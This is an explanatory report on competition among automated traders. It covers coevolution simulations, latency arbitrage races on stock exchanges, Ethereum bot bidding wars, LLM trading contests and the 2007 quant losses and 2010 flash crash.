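Dave Cliff's group at the University of Bristol studies what happens when all the traders in a market adapt to one another. In *Exploring Coevolutionary Dynamics of Competitive Arms-Races Between Infinitely Diverse Heterogenous Adaptive Automated Trader-Agents*, Alexandrov, Cliff and Figuero (2021) asked whether such traders could settle on strategies that suit one another but earn less than they could, and whether anyone could tell when this had happened. Their study allows infinitely many strategies, whereas earlier studies usually limited traders to three or four fixed ones.

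In its first set of experiments, a single number between −1 and 1 determines each trader's behaviour. At −1, the trader slightly improves on the best price in the order book. At 0, it picks a random price that would not lose money. At 1, it offers the worst price it is willing to accept, giving up its whole profit margin. A trader tries a slightly different number for a while and keeps it if it earns more.

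When only one buyer and one seller could adapt, the researchers could map where every combination of their two numbers would lead. The pair sometimes drifted at random at first, but then settled at about −0.75 for the buyer and 0.75 for the seller. With 50 adapting traders, the same map would need 50 dimensions, so the researchers instead used a recurrence plot, which marks each time the whole market returns close to an earlier state. The plot had some structure, but not enough to explain what the market was doing or where it was going.

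The second set of experiments uses genetic programming, which lets traders evolve programs of any length. In one run, 50 buyers started with the rule of slightly improving on the best price and evolved for 40 generations. Their profits rose briefly and then fell steadily. Alexandrov and colleagues attribute the fall to price competition. A trader that improves the price by two cents loses the deal to one that improves it by three, and so on until no margin is left.

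Profit is therefore a poor measure of progress, because traders can keep getting better at beating their current rivals while all of them earn less. Comparing the programs is also difficult, because programs that look completely different can do the same thing. By generation 30, the most profitable buyer's program made ten small price adjustments that added up to 34. If an earlier program had produced the same result with different code, an automated text comparison would not detect that the old strategy had returned.

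One alternative, which the researchers had begun to explore, is to test current traders against saved copies of their rivals from earlier generations. The results can still be hard to interpret, because strategies can form a cycle like rock, paper, scissors, in which each beats the one before it and none is best overall. Alexandrov and colleagues did not establish whether their larger markets ever settle, and they present the paper as a description of an unsolved problem. Falling profits are similarly hard for a trading firm to interpret, because its algorithm may be improving, but more slowly than its rivals'.

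### FinEvo and its 20 kinds of trader

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinEvo*, put 20 kinds of trader in one simulated order book and use an equation to update how common each kind is. In simplified form, the change in a strategy's share of the population over a short period is:

Δx_k ≈ β·x_k·(V_k − V̄) + μ·(m_k − x_k) + x_k·(s_k − s̄)

The first term, selection, is the replicator equation from earlier in the report multiplied by a strength, β. V_k is the strategy's estimated long-run value, and V̄ is the population average. The second term, innovation, pulls the strategy's share, x_k, towards a randomly drawn target, m_k, at speed μ. The third term is perturbation, in which s_k is a random shock to the strategy and s̄ is the average shock, weighted by population share. Subtracting s̄ keeps the shares adding up to 1.

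Suppose a strategy has 10% of the population, a value 0.2 above the average and a target share of 5%, and that β is 1 and μ is 0.1. Selection adds 2 percentage points and innovation removes 0.5, so without a shock the strategy's share rises to 11.5%. Despite its name, the innovation term only moves traders among the 20 existing kinds, so no new kind ever appears, although individual traders can learn.

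Some of the 20 follow fixed rules, such as trend following. Others are neural networks that forecast prices, including two called Informer and TimeMixer, or reinforcement-learning programs. The rest are LLM agents that read news, including FinCon, ReAct and CoT. They all run on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so their results may not apply to agents built on newer models. Zou and colleagues ran each experiment 128 times. The winners varied with conditions:

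| Experiment | What happened to the strategies |
|---|---|
| Sudden good news | CoT lost its dominance, and several others gained, including ReAct |
| Sudden bad news | The population became concentrated in LLM agents, mainly FinCon and ReAct |
| Real news from 7 July 2025 | TimeMixer and Informer earned the most, while most others lost money, including FinCon, ReAct and CoT |
| Rising market, October 2024 to July 2025 | The largest strategy had an average share of 45% |
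| Falling market, January to October 2022 | The largest strategy had an average share of 24% |

The paper reports that LLM agents ranked consistently higher in both the rising and the falling market. It ranks traders by how often they finish in the top three, which they can do even while losing money. GPT-4o-mini's training data also run to late 2023, so they may include the outcomes of the events of 2022.

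The results for 7 July are hard to take literally. TimeMixer's return is 6.738 and its largest fall from a peak is 0.790, with no units given. If these are fractions, it lost 79% of its wealth at some point but finished the day with nearly eight times its starting wealth. ReAct lost money overall but has a Sharpe ratio of about 16, which would require extremely large swings in its returns or an unusual way of calculating the ratio.

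Zou and colleagues also removed one term of the equation at a time. Without innovation, the largest strategy's average share rose from 34% to 53%. Without selection, it fell to 7%, close to the 5% that each of 20 equal strategies would have. These results confirm that the program works as intended, but much of the outcome follows from the equation. The innovation term keeps pulling the population towards a random mixture, so removing it will reduce variety.

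The paper claims that a strategy's success depends on its competitors. This is very likely true, but the experiments change the news and the equation's settings, and none adds or removes a particular rival to see who benefits. The paper also describes strategies that rise and fall together as cooperating, although two trend followers can profit on the same days without cooperating.

### What carries over to real markets?

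Much of the research on whether AI traders create bubbles or learn to collude also relies on simulations, so the weaknesses of simulation matter there too. One weakness is that a simulated trader's profits depend on the opponents its designer chose. Dewhurst and colleagues' networks faced opponents that never changed their rules, and the evolving buyers in Bristol traded with sellers who picked prices at random. Real traders who keep losing may learn, leave the market, or keep trading because they need the currency or shares for another purpose. Without knowing how many would do each, nobody can treat the size of a simulated profit as a forecast.

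Trading costs can change which strategies survive as well as how much they earn, because the costs fall most heavily on strategies that trade often. FinEvo charges 0.5% for trading, but a single rate cannot represent a market in which large orders cost more than small ones and every cost depends on who else is trading. The range of possible strategies also limits what can evolve. The Santa Fe traders could look for trends only with four moving averages that the designers had chosen, and they could not respond to a rival by buying a faster connection.

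A simulated market can reproduce known features of real prices for the wrong reason, because many different mechanisms can produce extreme returns and volatility clustering. In the Santa Fe market, the version with faulty mutation resembled real markets more closely than the corrected one at the same learning speeds. Researchers often defend a simulation by pointing to this kind of resemblance. FinEvo has an excess kurtosis of 3.2 in the rising market and 4.3 in the falling one, while two older simulators stay below 0.6, and the paper presents this as evidence of realism.

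Another difficulty is that a period in the Santa Fe market has no fixed length. A firm that retrains its models every week therefore cannot tell from the results whether it is learning slowly or quickly by that market's standards.

Findings deserve more confidence when they hold across different models or follow from a simple argument. The fall in profits in the Bristol experiment comes from a single run of one model, but a simple argument supports it, because competitors who keep offering better prices will reduce one another's profit margins in almost any market. The claim that faster learning makes prices less stable has weaker support. After Ehrentreich's correction, it held only at learning speeds far above those in the original experiments.

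For a trading firm, a simulated market is more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating profits. Kestrel's engineers could evolve rivals against it in simulation and see whether any exploit the way it lowers its quotes when it holds too many shares. If one does, they can check whether the same sequence of orders would work against the real program. If none does, Kestrel may be safe, or the rivals may have been too simple to find the weakness.

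## What does competition look like in live markets?

Live competition is more informative than a simulation because rivals choose their own responses, but it is much harder to observe. Trading firms keep their algorithms secret, and ordinary market data show trades and standing offers but not who made them or who tried to trade and failed. Researchers have better records for some stock exchanges, where regulators gave them confidential data, and for blockchains, which publish their transactions. The public can also watch each trade in contests between LLM agents, though these are far smaller.

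### One stale quote

Latency arbitrage means profiting from public information by reacting to it before others do. Suppose Kestrel is offering 500 shares at $10.02 when the price of a stock-index future jumps in Chicago. The jump implies that each share is now worth $10.06, so Kestrel's offer is out of date, or stale.

1. Kestrel and five rival firms receive the news at the same moment.
2. Kestrel sends a message to cancel its offer. Each rival sends an order to buy at $10.02, with an instruction to cancel the order if it cannot trade immediately.
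3. The exchange puts the six messages in a queue and handles them one at a time.
4. If Kestrel's message comes first, the offer disappears and all five buy orders fail. If a rival's comes first, that rival buys 500 shares for 4 cents less than they are worth, gaining $20 at Kestrel's expense.

Sniping is trading against a quote that new information has made out of date, before the firm that posted it can cancel it. If Kestrel is trying to cancel such a quote and five equally fast firms are trying to trade against it, Kestrel loses five times in six, even though it knew the right price as soon as anyone did. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributes this to the design of the exchange, which treats time as continuous and processes orders one by one, so some message is always first however fast the firms become.

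Market makers recover these losses by widening their spreads. A later version of the model gives the spread at which making markets is just worthwhile:

λ_investor · h = (λ_public + λ_private) · L(h)

Here h is half the bid-ask spread, which a market maker earns from each ordinary investor, and λ_investor is how often such investors arrive. The other two rates are how often the share's value jumps on public news, which everyone sees, and on private news, which only an informed trader knows. L(h) is the market maker's average loss per jump, after subtracting the half-spread that the other side pays. Suppose ten investors arrive each minute, along with one public and one private jump of 4 cents each. Then 10h = 2 × (4 − h), so the full spread is about 1.3 cents. Without sniping on public news, 10h = 4 − h, and the spread falls to about 0.7 cents.

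The equation includes every public jump, even when a fast market maker cancels its quote in time. A firm that fast could snipe other firms instead, so it makes markets only if the spread pays as well as sniping.

### Shorter gaps, similar profits

Budish and colleagues tested their theory on S&P 500 futures, which trade in Chicago, and a fund that tracks the same index and trades in New York. When one price moves before the other, an arbitrageur can profit from the gap. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015), a summary of the work, reports that the typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 in 2011. The profit from each gap stayed roughly the same. Budish and colleagues valued arbitrage between this one pair at about $75 million a year.

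In the earlier example of density dependence, each extra dollar of capital moved the price and left less profit for everyone. But in a speed race, the prize depends on how far the news moved the price, and an additional racer does not change that. Competition affects how long the price gap lasts and who gets the money, so firms keep spending on speed. One company spent about $300 million on a private cable between Chicago and the New York area. The cable, completed in 2010, cut the round trip by about three milliseconds.

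### Counting the races

Ordinary order-book data cannot reveal a race, because the losers' messages never change the book. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which the FCA obtained by a legal request. The records cover 2.2 billion messages about the 350 largest UK-listed companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

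Their definition of a race requires at least two participants to try to take or cancel offers in the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the book, with at least one succeeding and at least one failing. The messages must also arrive too close together for one participant to be reacting to another. In the main analysis, the time limit varied from race to race but was never above 500 microseconds (millionths of a second).

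The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages arrived at random, two relevant ones would come within 200 microseconds of each other only once or twice a day, so chance explains almost none of the races. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, small random delays inside the exchange caused a message to win even though it had arrived after a rival's. A stock's races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of its trading volume.

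The average race was worth about £2. Roughly a fifth would have lost the winner money at the prices one second later, so even this kind of arbitrage carries some risk. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races were worth £60 million a year in the UK and about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion when they instead use fixed time limits between 50 microseconds and 3 milliseconds. It also assumes that other countries' markets resemble London's in 2015, so it is much less certain than the race counts.

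Six firms won 82% of the FTSE 100 races, and they also suffered 87% of the losses, since the same firms kept racing one another. Four of them were mainly snipers, taking about five times as much volume in races as they supplied. The other two also made markets on a large scale. This table divides all the volume traded in races according to who took the offer and who had posted it:

| Firm taking the offer | Posted by the four snipers | Posted by the two mixed firms | Posted by everyone else |
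|---|---|---|---|
| The four snipers | 5.7% | 17.2% | 34.3% |
| The two mixed firms | 2.5% | 6.4% | 13.3% |
| Everyone else | 3.2% | 7.4% | 10.1% |

These trading records provide something close to a food web for a live market. Over a third of the volume came from the four snipers taking offers posted by firms outside the top six. Those slower firms may still make money overall, because the spread they earn from ordinary investors can cover what they lose to snipers. We can't tell from these records, because they cover only one exchange and firms often close their positions on another. For the same reason, Aquilina and colleagues had to estimate profits by comparing the race price with the market price ten seconds later.

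### Being faster than everyone else

The London records cover only nine weeks, but Swedish data show how the fast firms did over five years. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) uses a regulator's records of trades in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. The records cover every trading venue and identify each firm, and the sample includes 16 high-frequency firms. The data leave out failed orders and running costs, so they show trading revenue but not profit.

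To measure speed, Baron and colleagues looked for cases where someone accepted a firm's standing offer and the firm then sent an aggressive order in the same stock. They used the shortest times between the two trades to estimate how quickly the firm could react. The fastest firm's time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. The average for all 16 firms stayed near 25 milliseconds, because many did not try to be the fastest.

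A firm's speed rank predicted its revenue better than its absolute speed did. A firm that halved its reaction time while its rivals did the same gained nothing, just as prey gain nothing by running faster if their predators speed up too. The fastest firms earned no more per krona traded than slower ones, but they earned more in total because they reached more opportunities first. The median firm earned 6,990 kronor a day in these stocks, while a firm at the 90th percentile earned 61,354.

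There is good evidence that being faster than its rivals raises a trading firm's revenue. Baron and colleagues tested whether speed leads to profit or successful firms can simply afford faster equipment. They used two upgrades, in 2011 and 2012, to the service that lets firms place their computers beside the Stockholm exchange's. Some firms became faster than their rivals as a result and others fell behind. The firms that moved up the speed ranking performed better afterwards.

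New firms entered, but revenue did not become less concentrated over the five years. The entrants tended to be slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2014) had already found a similar concentration in S&P 500 futures, so the pattern is not unique to Sweden.

### Does speed lower costs for other investors?

Trading costs fell considerably when computers replaced people on trading floors. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the decline came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were racing over microseconds. The decline is therefore not good evidence that the later race was beneficial.

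Evidence from the later period is mixed on whether faster trading improves liquidity. In a 2015 paper, Brogaard, Hagströmer, Nordén and Riordan found that market makers were the main buyers of the 2012 Stockholm upgrade, and that the market became more liquid afterwards, even for traders who had not upgraded. Shkilko and Sokolov found that trading costs fell when rain and snow disrupted the microwave links between Chicago and New York, temporarily removing the fastest firms' advantage.

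These results are compatible because firms can use speed in opposite ways. A market maker that can cancel quickly can quote a narrow spread, whereas a faster sniper forces market makers to quote a wider one. A fast firm's entry therefore helps other investors if the firm mostly makes markets, but can hurt them if it mostly snipes. In London, takers won about 90% of the races and traders cancelling their quotes won only 10%, so snipers usually beat market makers, at least during races.

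### Replacing the race with an auction

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then find a single price at which supply meets demand. If the news from Chicago arrives 40 milliseconds into the interval, Kestrel has another 60 milliseconds to cancel. Even if it fails to, its five rivals must bid against one another for the 500 shares, which pushes the price towards $10.06. A firm with a 10-microsecond advantage benefits only when news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which happens about one time in 10,000.

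Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17%. They calculate this by dividing the cost of races, about 0.53 hundredths of a percent of the value of other trading, by an average spread of just over 3 hundredths of a percent. This prediction has not been tested in a trial, and it relies on market makers passing on their savings in full, which they might not do if few of them compete.

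Batch auctions would also bring problems. An arbitrageur who buys in an auction and sells on a continuous exchange could complete one trade and miss the other. An exchange that adopted auctions alone might lose customers who want to trade immediately, and its prices would lag behind those elsewhere between auctions. Auctions would still leave market makers exposed to traders with private information. Some critics think races are too small a problem to justify rebuilding exchanges. Aquilina and colleagues agree that ordinary households need not worry about races when saving for retirement. But they argue that the cost matters to large investors, and that the firms earning billions from races have a strong incentive to defend the present system.

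### Bidding for first place on a blockchain

A blockchain is a shared public record that many computers update in batches called blocks. Ethereum, one of the largest, also runs programs called smart contracts. Some of these programs operate decentralized exchanges, where people trade digital tokens without handing them to a company. The order of transactions within a block can determine who profits, and until 2022 the operators who assembled Ethereum's blocks, called miners, chose that order. Miners generally put the transactions with the highest fees first, so bots competing for the same trade could win by offering higher fees as well as by being faster.

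*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs one of these contests from 15 November 2018. Somebody had offered to buy an obscure token called Free Coin at ten times its market price, apparently because of a typing error. A bot could buy the tokens for about 0.14 ether, Ethereum's currency, and sell them for 0.93. A smart contract could make both trades in a single transaction that would be cancelled if either failed, so the bot did not risk being left with unwanted tokens.

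Two bots opened the bidding for the opportunity at about 25 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of computation, then outbid each other dozens of times within seconds. The winning bid was 134.02 gwei and the losing bid was 133.76. The winner used 113,265 units and paid a fee of about 0.015 ether, leaving a profit of about 0.77 ether, or $260 at the exchange rate the researchers used. The losing bot's transaction failed, but the bot still paid for 33,547 units of computation.

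Charging the loser gives bots a reason to keep bidding. A bot that gives up pays part of its fee and gets nothing, so it may instead raise its bid slightly to try to win the whole prize. In this contest, both bots kept bidding for several seconds after the deciding bids, probably because the outcome had not yet reached them. Their last bids were above 7,700 gwei. The highest, at nearly 8,900, would have cost a winner about 1 ether in fees, more than the trade was worth.

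The blockchain records only the final transactions, so Daian and colleagues ran six computers in different places to collect the bids as they spread across the network. They found that the median winning bot kept about 65% of a trade's revenue after fees, and that most opportunities attracted only one bot. Their estimate of just over $6 million in total revenue is a minimum, because it covers only a few exchanges and the simplest kind of arbitrage.

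Turnover was faster than among the Swedish firms. One address earned much of the profit in late 2017 and early 2018, but a different one dominated by early 2019. Other leading addresses disappeared after their owners apparently failed to update their strategies. But one person can use several addresses, so the data may overstate turnover and understate concentration.

The researchers also started some of the competition. In August 2017 they published a post describing the opportunity and tested it with their own bot, which succeeded on about 58% of its attempts and could have earned an estimated $2,500 a day. Other bots soon overtook it, and most of the profitable bots in the 2019 paper appeared shortly after the post. The researchers later released a tool that lowered the cost of computation, and bots then needed it to compete. These events are unusually direct evidence of imitation, although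 the market was also growing at the time.

### Bots that copy and trap other bots

Rivals on a stock exchange see a trade only after it happens, but a transaction sent over Ethereum's public network is visible while it waits, and anyone can simulate what it would do. A bot can therefore copy a trade without any analysis of why it is profitable. It can check that the trade makes money, replace the original owner's address with its own, and submit the copy with a higher fee. The original bot's owner may earn nothing from discovering the opportunity.

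Owners can defend themselves with a contract that works only for them, but a copier may extract the individual trades and rebuild them in its own contract. Sending the transaction privately to whoever assembles the block is a stronger defence, if the recipient does not copy it too.

Some bots look for a person about to make a large purchase, buy the same token first and sell it as soon as the purchase has raised the price. This is called a sandwich attack, and it gave others an opportunity to profit by setting traps for the bots. In 2021 a developer published a token called Salmonella, whose contract let its creator trade normally but gave anyone else only a fraction of what they should have received. The developer placed an order as bait, and sandwich bots that tried to exploit it lost money. US prosecutors later charged two brothers with taking about $25 million from sandwich bots in 2023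 by luring them into trades and then tampering with the block. The jury in their first trial, in 2025, did not reach a verdict.

A trap works because the target reacts predictably, as Kestrel does when it holds too many shares. A cautious bot can simulate a sale before it buys, but a better trap can behave differently in the simulation than in a real sale. Each defence makes a new kind of attack worth developing, so bots and traps coevolve in live markets.

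Daian and colleagues studied an older system, so their figures should not be used to estimate profits today. In 2022 Ethereum replaced its miners with validators, who put up money as a guarantee of good behaviour, and many bots now bid in private auctions run by specialist block builders. Private bids help protect strategies from copying but make the competition harder for outsiders to measure.

### What can a contest between language models show?

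The research company Nof1 ran the first Alpha Arena contest for about two and a half weeks in October and November 2025. It gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures, with the same data and instructions and no human help. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max reportedly came first with a gain of about 22%, and DeepSeek's model gained about 5%. The models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI reportedly lost between 30% and 63%.

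Luck could easily have produced a winner like this. Suppose six traders have no skill, make independent bets and have a volatility of 100% a year, which is plausible for cryptocurrency bought partly with borrowed money. Over 17 days, the standard deviation of each trader's return is about 22%, and the best of the six gains about 27% on average. Real skill would also have been hard to detect, because a model with a true Sharpe ratio of 2 has an expected t-statistic of only 0.43 after 17 days.

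A later contest moved to US shares and ran the models under several sets of rules, including one that showed them how their rivals were doing. An unreleased xAI model reportedly won. Varying the rules helps show whether a result depends on a model's instructions, but all the versions traded through the same few weeks. If share prices rose, that rise would have made any version that tended to buy look skilful.

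These contests can show more about behaviour than about skill. A model that makes 200 trades in two weeks provides 200 chances to observe how it sizes its bets and whether it stays within its risk limits. A live contest also charges real trading costs and fills orders at real prices. That is an advantage, since Xia and colleagues found that only 47 of the 80 trading systems they examined came with a description of how orders would be carried out.

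However, the contests provide very limited evidence about competition. Accounts of $10,000 hardly affect the price of bitcoin, so the models, unlike the snipers in London, did not change what their rivals could earn. To see whether models respond to one another, researchers have to put them in a market small enough for their actions to affect prices.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, did this in a simulated market, which also allowed them to repeat each experiment. Six LLM agents forecast an asset's price for 50 periods and earned more for accurate forecasts. The asset paid an average dividend of 3, the interest rate was 5%, and the simulation set each price by this rule:

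price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The asset's value on these terms is 3/0.05, or 60. But if all six agents forecast a price of 100, the current price becomes about 98, so an agent that knows the true value can still lose out by ignoring what the others expect. Of the 15 models tested, some of the more advanced ones kept the price near 60 when they traded only with copies of themselves, but began to follow trends when grouped with agents that did. This sometimes let them earn more than less capable models, but could also make prices more volatile.

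Saxena and colleagues also found that repeating the same mixed market could give very different outcomes, which is a good reason to be cautious about contests that run only once. Their agents earned money for forecasting and never had to buy or sell anything, so the result shows that language models can adapt to their rivals, but not that they would do so profitably on a real exchange.

### Where the money goes

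One way to test whether a race to trade on public news benefits others is to ask what would have happened without the winner. In London, the next sniper would usually have made the same trade within a fraction of a millisecond, and the price would have been corrected almost as quickly. The winner's extra speed was very valuable to its owner but did almost nothing for anyone who relied on the price. A market maker's speed more clearly benefits others, because without it the firm would have to quote a wider spread.

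Arbitrage can be more useful on a blockchain. Some decentralized exchanges set prices by a formula and adjust them only when someone trades, so they depend on arbitrageurs to keep their prices in line with the rest of the market. The bots' bidding over who trades first does not improve those prices. Nor does it help someone who mistyped an order, because that person loses the same amount whichever bot wins.

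Firms racing between exchanges spend money on cables, specialized chips and engineers who could have done other work, while a bot that raised its fee mostly transferred money to a miner, which uses up fewer of society's resources. But Daian and colleagues warn that large enough rewards could tempt miners to rewrite recent blocks and take past profits for themselves, which would endanger everyone who uses the blockchain. They judged that the sums available on Ethereum in 2019 were already large enough to make such attacks realistic.

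## Does competition between algorithms make markets unstable?

Competition between trading algorithms makes markets cheaper to use and prices more accurate on most days, but it can also make occasional breakdowns more likely. A market maker that quotes a wide spread loses customers to a rival with a narrower one, and arbitrageurs close price gaps in a fraction of a second. But competition also reduces the profit on each trade, and firms may borrow more to keep their returns up. If they have all found the same opportunities, they end up holding similar positions, which is known as crowding, and may all need to close them at once.

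One firm's faulty software can also disrupt a market, as Knight Capital's did in 2012. The breakdowns of August 2007 and May 2010 are better evidence about the effects of competition, because most of the systems involved seem to have worked as their designers intended.

### The quant losses of August 2007

Several of the most successful quantitative hedge funds, which choose trades with computer models, suffered record losses in the second week of August 2007. Press reports put their losses for the month so far at between 5% and 30%. The US stock market rose on the first two of the three worst days. Most of the funds were market-neutral, meaning they bought some shares and sold short an equal value of others, so that gains and losses from a general rise or fall in prices would largely cancel out.

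The funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple market-neutral strategy instead. Each day it takes this position in every share:

position = −(r − r̄) / N

Here r is the share's return on the previous day, r̄ is the average return of all shares and N is the number of shares. The strategy buys shares that did worse than average and sells short those that did better, so it profits if the previous day's moves partly reverse. Like a market maker, it supplies liquidity by buying what others are eager to sell. It loses money when prices keep moving in the same direction, as they do when somebody is selling off a large portfolio, so a sudden loss can reveal such a sale.

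The strategy's average return before trading costs fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.13% in 2007. Nobody could have earned the early figure, because that would have required trading nearly 5,000 stocks every day at the high costs of the time. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline to competition, better technology, calmer markets and the change to quoting prices in cents. The decline was good for other investors, since the strategy's return is roughly what they pay to trade immediately.

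A fund could make up for lower returns with leverage, which is the total value of its long and short positions divided by its capital. Khandani and Lo calculated the leverage needed to match the average return of 1998, when they assume it was 2:1:

leverage = 2 × (average return in 1998) / (average return now)

To keep its average return at the 1998 level, a fund using this strategy would have needed leverage of nearly 8:1 in 2006 and 9:1 in 2007. At 8:1, its daily returns in 2006 would have varied about two and a half times as much as in 1998, so it would have been taking much more risk.

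Leverage has an even larger effect on forced trading. Suppose a fund with $100 million of capital owns $400 million of shares and has sold short another $400 million, so its leverage is 8:1. If the shares it owns fall by 2% and those it has shorted rise by 2%, it loses $16 million. Its leverage is then about 9.5:1, and it must trade $128 million of shares to return to 8:1. A fund with the same capital and leverage of 2:1 would lose $4 million and need to trade only $8 million. With four times the leverage, the first fund must trade sixteen times as much, which pushes prices further against every fund with similar positions.

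This table shows the simulated strategy's returns during the crisis:

| Date in 2007 | Strategy at 2:1 | Strategy at 8:1 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

Khandani and Lo think a large fund or a bank's trading desk suddenly liquidated a market-neutral portfolio, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases to close short positions raised the prices of shares they had shorted. Those funds then cut their positions, which caused more losses on Wednesday and Thursday. The rebound on Friday supports this explanation, because prices would not have recovered so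 quickly if the shares' underlying value had changed.

A fund that kept the strategy running at 8:1 leverage all week would have lost about 5.5%. One that halved its positions before Friday would have lost about 15%, and one that closed them would have lost about 24%. Cutting risk was sensible for each fund on Wednesday night, since none could know when the selling would stop, but it harmed them as a group.

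The same strategy had no comparable losses in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to collapse. Khandani and Lo suggest this was because fewer firms then traded both bonds and shares, less money followed market-neutral strategies, and those strategies used less leverage. All three conditions changed as the business grew, so comparing 1998 with 2007 links the 2007 losses to competition more closely than the events of one week could.

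### How much of this did anyone observe?

The funds' losses and the movements in share prices are on record. Khandani and Lo inferred the forced sale, its size and the seller's motive from a simulated portfolio. They also inferred the rise in leverage from it, by calculating how much funds would have needed to maintain their returns. They had no data on what funds actually borrowed, and some may have accepted lower returns instead.

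The paper gives good reasons to expect that the funds held similar positions. The funds studied the same historical data, which would lead them to the same anomalies, and many bought risk models from a few suppliers, such as MSCI/BARRA, Northfield and APT. But without data on the funds' holdings, nobody can tell how much of the overlap came from shared suppliers and how much from independent research that reached the same conclusions.

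In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) used individual trade records and portfolios based on five well-known anomalies. Portfolios that bought cheap shares fell steadily through July, while those that bought shares with rising prices or earnings gained, which suggests that some funds began selling weeks before the crisis. The researchers date one burst of selling to 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August and a longer one to 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m.

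They also found that market makers probably made the crisis worse by withdrawing money from 8 August. Traders who bought shares under pressure and held them longer earned more that week, while those who had to sell within minutes tended to lose. Firms with short holding periods therefore had a reason to leave just as other funds needed buyers.

Khandani and Lo claimed in their first paper that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. They withdrew that claim in the second, because even those directly affected may have seen only their own part of it. They call their conclusions speculative and tentative. Forced selling by similar funds still explains the pattern well. Competition is a plausible reason why those funds were so exposed, but the evidence for this is weaker.

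### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points and quickly recovered most of the loss. It closed 348 points lower, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The crisis began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that trades on CME Group's exchange in Chicago. The CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the joint report of the US regulators for futures and shares, gives the official account:

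1. At 2:32 p.m., when worries about Greece had already made the market volatile, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 contracts. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the crucial detail, which is that the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time".
2. High-frequency firms and other intermediaries bought the first contracts. The high-frequency firms built up a net holding of about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. The price fell by about 3% in those four minutes.
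3. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts, or 49% of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%. Orders to buy had shrunk to $58 million from $6 billion at the start of the day, as the trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports.
4. One second later, an automatic safeguard at CME paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover.

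The regulators compared the trading in the third step to a game of hot potato. The fast firms bought contracts only briefly and didn't want to keep them, so they passed the same ones around. Volume was very high even though almost nobody was willing to hold what the investor was selling.

The selling program responded to that volume by selling more, as though the market could absorb it. Its target for each minute was 9% of the contracts traded in the minute before, so if 20,000 contracts traded in one minute, its target for the next was 1,800. If fast firms doubled the volume by trading among themselves, the target rose to 3,600, even though no new buyer had arrived. By a simple calculation, its sales could keep accelerating without any other trading if each contract it sold changed hands more than about 11 times within a minute, because each sale would then add more than one contract to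 the next minute's target. Even below that rate, the program could cause damage, because any extra trading among the fast firms made it sell faster.

The crisis then spread to individual shares. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading after unusually large price moves, so that people could check whether the data were correct. These safeguards were individually reasonable, but together they removed much of the market's liquidity. With most buyers and sellers gone, some shares briefly traded for a cent and others for $100,000, at quotes that market makers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them.

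*The Flash Crash*, a study by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, used records that identify the account behind each E-mini trade. It classifies only 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, 179 as intermediaries and 1,263 as fundamental buyers, which mostly bought to hold. About 5.1 million contracts traded on 6 May, up from an average of 2.4 million over the previous three days. The high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash, and the published version of the study finds that they traded much as they had before it. They had always kept their holdings small and sold quickly. This does little harm when other buyers arrive within seconds, but it meant the high-frequency traders could not absorb 75,000 contracts when buyers failed to arrive that quickly.

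### Who caused the flash crash?

The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that government officials had confirmed the seller was the fund manager Waddell & Reed. It is less certain that its program caused the crash. The program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the rest as prices recovered. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program mainly waited for buyers to accept its offers, which would have put less direct pressure on the price than in the official account.

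CME Group (2010) responded that its markets had functioned properly, pointed to bad economic and political news from Europe, and argued that futures had moderated the crisis. At the worst point, E-mini prices moved within a range as small as a fifth of the range for the main fund tracking the S&P 500, and CME did not have to cancel any trades. CME had an obvious interest in defending its exchange. Its evidence supports the view that liquidity became even worse in shares than in futures, but it does not show that the trouble started in shares.

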